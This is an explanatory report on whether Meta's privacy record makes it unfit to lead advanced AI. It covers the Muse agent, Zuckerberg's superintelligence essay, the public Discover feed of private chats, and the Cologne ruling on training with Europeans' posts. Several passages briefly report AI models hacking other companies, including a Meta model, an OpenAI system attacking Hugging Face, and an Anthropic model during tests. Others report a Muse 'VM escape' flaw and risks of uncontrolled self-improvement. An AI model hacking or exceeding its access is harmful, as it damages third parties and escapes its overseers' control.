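# Does Meta's record on privacy and misinformation show that it is unfit to lead advanced AI?

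## What does Meta want to build, and why do critics say its record rules it out?

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, earns most of its money from advertising. Since 2025 its stated goal has been to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and make it available to billions of people. Critics say the company's record on privacy and misinformation makes it unfit to do this. Three recent episodes stand out: Meta's AI app published conversations that users thought were private, Meta trained AI on Europeans' posts without asking for consent, and it ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States.

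Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's co-founder and chief executive, also controls the company. On 20 October 2026 seven Chan Zuckerberg holding companies, which together held about 56.1% of the shareholder votes, approved a new class of non-voting shares. The other shareholders had no say in the decision and learned of it from Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). From January 2027 Meta can use the new shares to raise money or pay staff without diluting existing votes, including Zuckerberg's. A special committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the plan.

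Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) require most directors to be independent, even though Meta is a "controlled company". According to *Meta Sees Red Agenda*, some, including Hillary Sale, who teaches corporate governance at Georgetown University, contend that Zuckerberg's votes nonetheless make him immune from the board's input.

Meta builds its most advanced models in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first Muse model, with benchmark results that Fortune (2026) judged competitive but not dominant. Muse Spark was closed, unlike Meta's earlier Llama models, which developers could download and build on. *Life After Llama* counted this as a significant loss for those developers. Meta partly reversed this in August by openly releasing the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough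 to run on a personal computer. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, called it "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

Later that month, Meta introduced Muse, the product that matters most for this dispute. It is an AI agent, a program that acts for its user as well as answering questions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate a bill and keep working after the user closes the app. To do this, it needs access to email and other accounts, and SiliconANGLE pointed out that these contain far more personal information than Facebook or Instagram has access to.

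### Personal superintelligence and the balance of power

Zuckerberg announced in a public letter in July 2025 that Meta's goal is to build what he calls personal superintelligence, a highly capable AI agent for each person that pursues that person's aims. He made the full case on 10 August 2026 in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*.

In the essay, Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. It would have to rank some values above others, and somebody would lose. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to rely on perfecting one system, and that safety should come from a balance of power, with many agents and several competing laboratories checking one another as rival interests do in a democracy or a market.

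Zuckerberg illustrates this with the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but he expects that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone did. He argues similarly that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had the same tool, people would use it to find and repair the weak points first. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train powerful models and keep them for itself. He also warns that a policy slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign rivals take the lead.

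The essay also changes the meaning of "alignment", which AI researchers commonly use for the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Zuckerberg uses it for an agent that shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, alignment with individuals' interests will have been solved.

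He accepts that the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might get at least 100 times more intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined. In response, he proposes that Meta and others build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement, while keeping the large majority of it for people's own purposes. On biological weapons, he wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models and governments to control dangerous materials. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy".

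Two of the essay's promises bear directly on trust. The first is a private mode in which not even Meta could read what a user tells an agent. The second is a role for Meta's independent directors in decisions about releasing new models. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should make these decisions alone, and that Meta is giving the directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them.

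### What Meta has carried out so far

Meta launched part of a private mode, Incognito Chat for its chatbot Meta AI, in May 2026, before the essay appeared. Creative Collaboration's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* (2026) describes a secure processing environment that Meta says it cannot see into, with conversations deleted by default.

An agent is harder to seal off than a chat, because it holds passwords and works across other services. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a self-contained computer simulated in Meta's data centres. Meta promised in its launch announcement not to pass conversations or stored data to its advertising systems. However, it can train on what people ask its models unless they switch this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The full private mode, Muse Confidential VM, would encrypt the whole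 machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta promised it for "later this year", and it appears not to have shipped by early December 2026.

Meta's board already had a committee responsible for AI. Its *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) covers "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation" along with privacy and the well-being of young users. But general oversight is a weaker power than approving release criteria. Meta's current safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, predates the essay. Under it, the Chief AI Officer approves releases, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general. Meta does not appear to have published any document that puts the August plan into effect.

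### The critics' argument

Put in order, the case against Meta runs as follows.

1. Meta released products first and left users to protect themselves from the consequences.
2. The same leadership and the same incentives remain.
3. Advanced AI needs care before release, because people cannot undo some of its harms afterwards.
4. So Meta is unfit to develop and release advanced AI.

Different critics supply different steps of the argument. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, comes closest to making the whole argument. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals. For the first step, Newton recalls in *Superintelligence is a dragon*, his answer to the essay, that Zuckerberg promoted Facebook, too, as democratic empowerment. What followed included a public-nuisance finding in New Mexico over dangers to children, and claims by four US states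 for $1.4 trillion in penalties over related failures.

On the second point, Newton notes that the essay's policy proposals closely fit Meta's business: faster construction of data centres, looser limits on training data, and legal protection for training models on the output of rivals' models. He also contrasts the essay's language of empowerment with the company's conduct in Louisiana, where, The New York Times reported, officials announced a vast Meta data centre after dozens of non-disclosure agreements and without first holding a public meeting.

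Newton's main objection is to the third step. He argues that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and doesn't address whether anyone can control the systems at all. Adjusting the strategy once harm appears works only for harms that leave time to adjust. Newton finds nothing in the essay about "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His objection is broader and less specific to Meta. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote him asking why Meta thinks that it "or anyone" could control something far smarter and faster than people. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development. If he is right, every AI laboratory is unfit, including Meta, and the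 three episodes are hardly needed to show it.

Andrew Hutchinson of the trade publication Social Media Today deals almost entirely with the first step. In *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* (Hutchinson, 2026), he lists past accusations that Meta misused people's data and takes them as a sign that the company puts innovation before safety. A month earlier, in Social Media Today, he doubted that many users would trust Meta with medical, financial and household information, but acknowledged that usefulness had outweighed privacy worries before and might do so again.

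The surveys Hutchinson cites partly support the claim of distrust. In a 2023 survey by Forbes Advisor, people in the United Kingdom trusted Meta with their data less than any other technology company, and 48% called it untrustworthy in that respect. In February 2025, the market research firm Forrester surveyed online adults in the United States and the United Kingdom, and only a third trusted Meta at least as much as they had in 2024. Hutchinson gives no sample size for either survey. Forrester's *Meta* (2025) also reports that 52% of online adults in the United States felt more negative about social media in general than a year before. All three surveys predate the Muse models, and none included a question about whether Meta could test a dangerous model competently.

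Matt Lane, senior policy counsel at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, only partly agrees with these critics. He told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right that open-source AI matters. Lane argues that people need shared access to open-source AI to defend things like voting and benefits systems against AI-assisted hacking. But he objects that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, even fully open AI, only Meta would benefit.

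### The replies

One reply to the critics is that a company might run a social network carelessly and still be careful in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, because these are different tasks done by different specialists. Meta does have a separate process for such testing. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI.

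Meta's staff, with outside experts where Meta thinks them relevant, first work out scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe. They then test how much the model would contribute to such a scenario, usually before adding its safety protections. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level, which determines the protections the model must have. After adding those, staff assess the remaining risk, and the two officers either ask for more work or clear the model for release. Meta also commits to publishing a report on the tests and the reasons for release with each major new model.

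The people at Meta have partly changed as well, which bears on the second step, though Zuckerberg's control has not changed. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reported that Dawn Song became Meta's head of AI research in June 2026. Newton notes that in July Song was among more than 1,100 AI company employees who asked the US government for a framework to slow development.

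A second defence is that Meta now takes more care before release. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg says Meta held Muse back for several months to make it safe and secure, without waiting for rivals to do the same. He adds that every lab already has reason to be careful because it faces "significant liability" for harm.

The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* supports this claim, describing Muse's security design as "more considered than the usual launch-day assurances". A separate program called Sentinel sits between the agent and the internet, allows low-risk actions and pauses consequential ones to ask the user. This is probably the strongest outside endorsement of Meta's recent work, though it covers one product's design and not the company's fitness to lead advanced AI.

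According to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, the design also had a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases, and Meta hurried to fix it shortly before launch. Defenders can point out that Meta fixed the flaw in time, though critics can respond that it was still there so close to launch.

The fullest available comparison of Meta with its rivals is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is Aguirre's organisation and therefore a party to the argument, but the experts assigned the grades. Meta came fourth, up from sixth in the previous edition, with a D+ (1.32 on a scale where an A is worth 4). The table shows Meta alongside the three leaders, the company just below it and Elon Musk's xAI.

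| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D |

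Meta trails the three leaders in every row. Its strongest area is its written framework. On current harms, an area that includes user privacy, it falls below Z.ai, a Chinese company it beats overall. The reviewers said Meta's framework was more detailed than before, but asked for measurable risk thresholds and a way to audit compliance. They thought Meta had undermined its reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near danger limits.

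The evidence for those grades stops at 3 June 2026, before the summer's most alarming events. AI models hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and Chan and Ortutay report that one of Meta's own models did so days before the essay came out. Aguirre treats this as evidence about Meta, but its rivals' models have also been involved in hacking. An OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Newton mentions hacking by an Anthropic model during tests. A defender can fairly ask why these failures should disqualify Meta alone.

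Zuckerberg's most fundamental reply is that it would be worse for a few cautious laboratories to keep superintelligence to themselves, because nobody could check them. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks that others raise. But opening models to everyone also has drawbacks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that models with open weights fared worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as agents.

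The argument against concentration also applies to Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. He acknowledges in the essay that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", but answers that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases. He urges the others to adopt a structure like the one he has promised for Meta's board.

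## How did private conversations with Meta AI end up in a public feed?

The first of the three episodes began on 29 April 2025, when Meta launched its chatbot, Meta AI, as a standalone app. The app had a Discover feed, a public stream of other people's prompts and the chatbot's answers. Meta (2025) called it "a place to share and explore how others are using AI" and promised that nothing would appear there unless the user chose to post it. That was literally true, since chats appeared only when users posted them, but many users apparently had no idea that they were doing so.

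Some of these people had not gone looking for a chatbot. Meta made the new app by renaming Meta View, which owners of its Ray-Ban smart glasses used to set up the glasses and import photos. Meta assured those owners that the core features would stay the same and that their chats were "not public unless you choose to share them". Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok* put Meta View's downloads before the change at 2.5 million.

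### From a chat to a public post

Conversations started out private. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo (*PSA*, 2025) that once the chatbot had answered, the user could tap a "Share" button at the top right of the screen. According to Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it’s not a bug* (2025), this opened a preview of the post. A second tap, on "Post" or "Post to feed", made the conversation public. On 12 June, before Meta added a stronger warning, Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) mentioned that there was also a small disclaimer.

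Much of the trouble came from the word "Share". On a phone, it usually opens a menu for sending something to someone the user chooses, but in Meta AI it led to the public feed. Many users seem to have thought the button only saved the conversation, according to both Android Authority and TechRadar's *I don't like the idea of my conversations with Meta AI*.

Even someone who understood the button could end up with a bigger audience than they wanted. According to Make Tech Easier's *Master These Tricks to Keep Your Meta AI Chats Private*, the only way to share a chat with friends was to post it to the Discover feed first. Taking the post down later also cut off the friends' access. This is probably the most damaging detail about the design, because people had to make a chat public to do something ordinary and private. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini let people share a chat through a link.

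Posts were also easy to trace to their authors because people logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts. 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* reports that its reporter could "trivially" connect almost all the chats to real people. Some posts appeared alongside Instagram profiles with full names. Readers didn't need an account of their own, and a Malwarebytes writer opened one sensitive conversation without logging in.

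Quartz's *Your Meta AI requests may not be as private as you think* reports that users had to select "share" and then "post" before a chat became public. The article also loosely suggests that anyone who used Meta AI through a public Instagram account would have their searches exposed, but a public account only made the author of a post easier to identify.

### What people found in the feed

Fast Company warned within a week of the launch that the feed was "a privacy disaster waiting to happen", according to Quartz. The feed drew wide attention only in June, when the technology investor Justine Moore described on X what she had seen in an hour of browsing. Her list, which Gizmodo reproduced, included medical and tax records, private details of court cases, home addresses, confessions of affairs and draft apology letters for crimes.

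Reporters who opened the app found more such posts. TechCrunch found medical questions from people who also gave their age and occupation, according to Ticong's *‘Incredibly Concerning’: Sensitive Meta AI Chats Exposed to Public* (2025). Business Insider described people writing about grief, child custody and money trouble. Malwarebytes found voice recordings, and messages about an employment dispute headed for arbitration. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* describes a user who had added "keep this private" to posts that were already public.

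Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the posts were accidents. Quartz reported 6.5 million downloads since the app's launch, a figure TechCrunch got from the analytics firm Appfigures. But most people who download a chatbot never post anything, and some of those who posted may have been joking or may not have cared who saw. Reporters also picked the most startling examples. Still, Android Authority's writer found the kind of material Moore had described within a few minutes, so the mistakes can't have been very rare.

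The coverage also cited Zuckerberg's May 2025 statement that one billion people a month used Meta AI. That much larger number counts everyone who used the chatbot anywhere on Meta's platforms, including inside WhatsApp and Instagram, so it can't be used to estimate how many people the feed exposed.

### Did users choose to publish?

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told Wired that chats stayed private unless users went through a multistep process to share them, and a spokesperson told Engadget that the steps were meant to create some friction. When Gizmodo asked why so many people seemed to have posted by mistake, Meta did not answer.

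Rachel Tobac, who runs the security firm SocialProof Security and previously worked with Meta, attributed the problem to users' expectations. She said people had "built a schema around AI chat bots" and did not expect their prompts to appear in a social feed, because other chatbots did not work that way. She considered such a mismatch a security problem as well as a usability problem.

Tobac's argument is more convincing. Meta described the taps accurately, but a person can tap twice on purpose without meaning to publish a chat. Someone who believed that "Share" saved the chat would have seen "Post" as another step in saving it. The user who wrote "keep this private" had evidently completed every step without understanding that the chat would become public.

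Meta also had reason to foresee the confusion. Gizmodo recalled that when Facebook introduced a search bar, some users typed searches into the box for writing posts and published them, thinking they were private. The payment app Venmo had similarly surprised its users by listing their payments publicly.

Several outlets quoted an apparent admission by the chatbot, which replied to a question about the affair that some users "might unintentionally share sensitive info". This is very weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible sentence about its maker without access to the maker's records. Meta's spokespeople made no such admission.

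### The warning, the petition and the end of the feed

By 17 June Meta had added an explicit warning that users' posts were "public and visible to everyone", that Meta might suggest their prompts on its other apps, and that they should avoid sharing personal or sensitive information. Beebom's *Meta AI App Now Warns Users Before Sharing Private Interactions* noted that Meta also greyed out the "Post to feed" button at first. According to Engadget, though, the warning seemed to appear only the first time a person shared something. Around the same time, most text conversations disappeared from the feed, leaving mainly AI-generated images and video.

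Users who had already posted a conversation by mistake had to fix it themselves. They could hide all their public prompts at once, but only by opening their profile, then "Data & Privacy", then "Manage your information".

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, wanted Meta to do more. Its petition *Meta: Shut Down Your Invasive AI Discover Feed. Now.* made five demands:

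- close the feed until real privacy protections were in place;
- keep all AI chats private unless users gave informed consent to sharing them;
- disclose how many people had shared private information unknowingly;
- offer one simple way, across all of Meta's platforms, to opt out of AI training;
- notify everyone whose chats might have become public, and let them delete the material permanently.

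More than 10,000 people had signed by 3 July, when Mozilla's *Help Users Stop Accidentally Sharing Private AI Chats* (2025) made milder requests. It asked Meta to show clear visual signs that a chat was going public, use plainer wording and the standard phone menu for sharing, and tell people who had already posted how to delete their posts. It no longer asked Meta to close the feed or disclose the number of accidental posts, and Meta does not appear to have published that number.

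According to Mozilla, Meta had contacted it in the meantime and "briefly" introduced a mandatory warning screen. If so, Meta built a safeguard that directly addressed the problem, then removed it within about three weeks. Mozilla was campaigning against the design and gave no dates for the screen, so its account is weaker evidence than the public posts themselves, but it fits Engadget's observation that the warning did not appear every time.

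The feed disappeared in stages. *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed* (Gánem, 2025) reported that in the autumn of 2025 Meta announced Vibes, a stream of short AI-generated videos that would replace it. By June 2026, the public conversations were gone and the app looked like a standard chatbot, according to The Verge's *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed*. Meta tells users on its 2026 help page for posting that they can post only AI-generated videos to the feed.

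So that particular danger is over. It is less clear whether Meta removed it to protect privacy. In Engadget's *Meta now has a feed for AI slop*, Zuckerberg presents Vibes as an early look at new product directions, which is a commercial reason.

### A bug that Meta fixed, and a similar mistake at OpenAI

The Discover feed worked as Meta had designed it, but an earlier problem with Meta AI was a software bug that users could not have prevented. TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, had found a way to see other people's prompts and the chatbot's answers. When a user edited a prompt, Meta's servers assigned an identifying number to the prompt and its answer. Hodkasia changed the number and received another user's prompt and answer, because the servers did not check whether he was allowed to see them.

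He reported the bug privately in December 2024. Meta fixed it in January 2025, paid him a reward and said it had found no evidence that anyone had abused it. This counts modestly in Meta's favour, since it had a working process for handling reports of security flaws. But that process is for software that doesn't work as its designers intended. The problem with the Discover feed was its intended design, so someone at Meta would have had to object to the product itself.

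OpenAI also misjudged how people share chats. At the end of July 2025, Fast Company reported that thousands of ChatGPT conversations were turning up in Google searches. OpenAI had let users create a link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. Within about a day of the report, OpenAI removed the box and began working to get the conversations out of search results. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, said the option had given people too many chances to share things by accident. ChatGPT still has shared links, and OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* that anyone who has one can view the chat and pass it on.

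The comparison with OpenAI helps Meta a little, because OpenAI's users had to tick a box that mentioned search engines and some still misunderstood. But Meta's response looks worse by comparison, because OpenAI withdrew the option that caused the trouble, whereas Meta added a warning and kept the feed for months. The warning came only days after the outcry in June, but about six weeks after the Fast Company story in May.

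### Has Meta become more careful since?

Meta's later decisions about privacy have been mixed. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and other content they see, except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It announced the change more than two months ahead and said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to target ads. But the only way to opt out was not to use the chatbot.

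The policy covers more than chats. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported that Meta may use any data people share with it, including data from business Google accounts, to train future AI and target advertisements. This differs from the Discover mistake because Meta disclosed it and other users cannot read the material. But Meta can still use ordinary Meta AI chats for its advertising business. People who want more privacy have to choose Incognito Chat or rely on Meta's separate promises for Muse.

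In May 2026 Meta also ended end-to-end encryption on Instagram, which had let users exchange messages that Meta could not read. Meta said very few people had used the option and pointed users to WhatsApp, which still encrypts messages between people in this way. Instagram users had to turn encryption on themselves, which helps explain the low use. Zuckerberg had published a plan in 2019 to build Meta's services around encrypted messaging. The reversal shows that Meta could also withdraw the private mode he has since promised for AI agents if it no longer suits the product.

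The closest test came in July 2026, when Meta let people generate images from adults' public Instagram accounts. It included those accounts by default, so owners who didn't want this had to find out about the feature and object. Meta can give people more control, as it does in the Meta AI and Vibes apps. According to the apps' help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, people can use settings to limit who may put them in generated media, and Meta will notify them when somebody does.

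Meta withdrew the Instagram feature within days, far sooner than it had retired the Discover feed. But more than a year after the Discover controversy, it had still released a product that depended on people's personal material without first finding out whether they wanted to take part.

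## Was Meta entitled to train AI on Europeans' posts without asking them?

On 27 May 2025 Meta began training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. It used an opt-out system, taking each person's posts unless that person objected. Critics wanted an opt-in system, which would have required each person's agreement first. A German court refused to block the training, but it decided in urgent proceedings, the day after a single hearing, and no court appears to have examined the question fully since.

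### The pause and the restart

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the European Union, about its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts in March 2024. In June it emailed users about a new privacy policy that would take effect on the 26th. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a critical analysis by a German professor of data protection law, calls the email cryptic. Meta had also hidden the objection form so well that news outlets published guides to finding it.

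On 6 June noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, announced complaints to regulators in 11 countries. Eight days later the DPC welcomed Meta's decision to pause the training. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the DPC attributed the pause to its own "intensive engagement" with the company, while noyb (2025) credits its complaints. Meta told users it was postponing the training because of feedback from regulators.

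The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, for a common position. In December, the board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which set out general criteria for training AI without consent but did not rule on Meta's plan (EDPB, 2024). SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* notes that the board gave a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate purpose, which is close to what Meta wanted to build. But the board left out two of the hardest questions. It did not analyse sensitive data, or whether companies may reuse data they collected for another purpose (DSRI, 2025).

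On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May. On 14 May noyb sent a cease-and-desist letter and threatened to seek an injunction. noyb calculated that damages of €500 for each of Meta's roughly 400 million European users would total about €200 billion. That figure assumes that every user would claim and win, so it indicates the size of the threat more than the likely damages. Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data for* (2025).

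A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had already applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. Meta began training four days later.

### What Meta changed in the meantime

The night before the hearing, the DPC published a list of improvements that Meta had made. According to *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta had:

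- notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and given them more time to respond;
- made the objection form easier to use, and ensured that it worked inside the apps and across Europe;
- told users how to make all their published posts private at once;
- updated its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering the model's answers;
- revised its written assessments of the risks and of its legal grounds.

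These were real changes, and they came because a regulator intervened before launch, which never happened with the Discover feed. But Meta did not concede the main point, and if people missed the notices or didn't understand them, their posts still went into the training data.

### What went into the training data

Meta's plan covered public posts, comments, photos, videos and profile pictures, as well as activity in public groups, going back to the day each person opened an account. It excluded the accounts of people under 18, and private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with Meta AI. The training data could still include photos of children that adults, schools or nurseries had posted publicly.

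Meta also planned to use people's interactions with its AI. Hamburg's data protection commissioner wrote in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that users could not object to this. A screenshot published by Pesch shows that Meta's objection form did cover such interactions by September 2025. The Cologne court didn't consider them, because the consumer organisation had limited its application to public posts. The interactions may be more intimate than those posts. The Discover feed showed that people had told Meta AI about their illnesses and legal troubles.

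### Three tests for one old post

Suppose a woman wrote a public Facebook post in 2014 about a holiday in Spain. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Meta needs a legal basis to train AI on it. Her consent would be one. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use personal data without consent in some circumstances. The privacy group noyb gives the example of a bank that films a thief, who is unlikely to consent.

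A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass three tests. It must have a real and lawful purpose, it must need the data to achieve that purpose, and the rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh that purpose.

According to noyb, Meta's purpose is to make money. Schrems argues that if the European Court of Justice wouldn't let Meta rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, Meta shouldn't be able to rely on it for AI training. The Cologne judges held, in the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, that a commercial purpose can be legitimate. Meta had described a specific product, an assistant adapted to regional customs, and was about to start work on it. The court seems right about purpose, because the advertising case didn't make commercial interests illegitimate in general.

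**Necessity.** noyb argues that Meta could learn European languages from the posts of people who agreed, and that 10% of users would be plenty. It adds that OpenAI and the French company Mistral built better models without access to social media data. The consumer organisation suggested using anonymised data, artificially generated data or chatbot interactions alone, and argued that Meta had to show that it needed each item.

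The court did not require Meta to show that it needed any particular post, because no developer could plausibly do so and the test would rule out AI training altogether. It accepted Meta's argument that the alternatives would lead to an "inferior product", according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR, allowing Meta to process users’*. noyb's 10% figure is only an estimate, but it raises a fair question, because a model's need for a great deal of data does not show that it needs data from people who never agreed.

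**Balance.** The last test depends largely on whether the woman could have expected this use of her post. In 2014 most people had never heard of training an AI. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, argued in a letter to Meta that people who posted years ago could not have expected it. The court agreed with the critics on this point, finding that users could expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced.

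Yet the court allowed Meta to use the old post. The woman had made it public herself, Meta would remove some identifying details, and she had about six weeks to object or make the post private. The judges also gave weight to the EU's aim of becoming a world leader in trustworthy AI.

The case for using old posts therefore depends heavily on the right to object. That right works for someone who reads the notice and understands it. The judges conceded that the average user could hardly assess the technical questions involved, but said that anyone in doubt could object. That is reasonable for attentive users, but it does little for the woman if she rarely opens Facebook any more.

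### Illnesses, and other people

Suppose the post also mentioned the woman's diabetes and her brother's depression. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects, with listed exceptions. The European Court of Justice has held that this prohibition can cover an entire dataset if it contains even one such item that the company cannot separate out. The Cologne court accepted that Meta's dataset would certainly contain such data.

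The consumer organisation argued that Article 9 prohibited the training. For the woman's diabetes, however, the court relied on an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, and she had chosen to tell everyone about it.

The brother made no such choice, and the court agreed that the exception didn't apply to him. It still allowed the training, by analogy with a 2019 European ruling on search engines. On this view, Article 9 protects the brother only once he asks Meta to remove his information. The judges reasoned that Meta was not looking for sensitive facts, and that reading Article 9 literally would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in Europe.

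This is probably the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link when somebody complains, but Meta cannot remove a post from a trained model in the same way. The brother would also have to find the post before he could complain. The judges had doubts too, and wrote that a court hearing the main case would have to consider asking the European Court of Justice.

The ordinary objection form does not help the brother either. According to HmbBfDI, it doesn't cover photos and posts on other people's accounts, so he would have to ask his sister to object or delete the post. Nobody can object to the use of posts published by schools, companies and other institutions. The court recognised these gaps, but thought the intrusion was small enough for Meta's interest to prevail. noyb's solution would not fully protect the brother either, because his sister cannot consent for him.

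Meta's measures for removing identifying details cover names, email addresses, phone numbers, bank details and similar information, but heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that faces in photos remain recognisable.

### Why a late objection cannot undo the training

A language model learns by predicting pieces of text and adjusting its numerical weights whenever a prediction is wrong. The holiday post changes many weights very slightly, and millions of other posts change the same weights again. After training, the model contains no separate copy of the post for Meta to find and delete. The sure way to remove the post's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive.

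Users can still object at any time, and Meta must then leave their posts out of future training. But HmbBfDI explains that an objection does not affect models Meta has already trained. The start date was therefore a deadline in practice, which the Norwegian Consumer Council considered unlawful because the GDPR lets people object "at any time". Malta's regulator, the IDPC, raised a related concern in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025), that people would be unable in practice to use their right to have data erased.

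The harm from training on people's posts depends on whether the model can reproduce them. Researchers have extracted training data from several companies' models, including Llama, and Pesch notes that such extracts have included personal contact information. The Cologne judges thought a model was unlikely to reproduce a fact about one person unchanged if it appeared only once in the data. They also relied on Meta's assurance that withdrawn data would have less influence as the company trained later models without it. That reasoning is weaker for models that Meta gives away because, as noyb points out, Meta can hardly recall a Llama model once people have downloaded it.

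### How far the Cologne ruling goes

The judgment, case 15 UKl 2/25, supports Meta, but it isn't a final verdict on the training. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges made only a summary review, and Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The judges could not refer questions to the European Court of Justice. They also relied on the fact that the DPC had not prohibited the training, although it had said it would keep monitoring the effects.

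Pesch criticises how the court reached its decision. The evidence that the objection form worked came from a Meta product director in California. His or her statements did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence, though Pesch has no reason to think they were false. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the plaintiff's side, told Pesch that the judges had said Meta's plan would clearly breach the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that limits how large platforms combine personal data across their services. The next day the court decided the opposite, reasoning that Meta was not linking the Facebook and Instagram data of the same person.

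The two attendees also said that the judges had suggested waiting two or three months, or starting with one platform, and that Meta refused. If they are right, the refusal is better evidence of Meta's fitness or unfitness than the legal outcome is. Meta had already waited almost a year, and a short delay would have allowed more scrutiny of a step that it could not easily reverse.

Lawyers for businesses have read the ruling more favourably. Freshfields, in *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), calls the decision convincing and expects it to influence other countries. But the firm overstates the support for the ruling when it claims that a European Commission decision from April 2025 backs the court's view on combining data for AI. The judges found that the excerpt Meta gave them did not settle how far the definition of combining data reached. Taylor Wessing is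 more cautious and warns companies that the ruling gives them no "free pass". Neither firm says in its article whether it acts for Meta.

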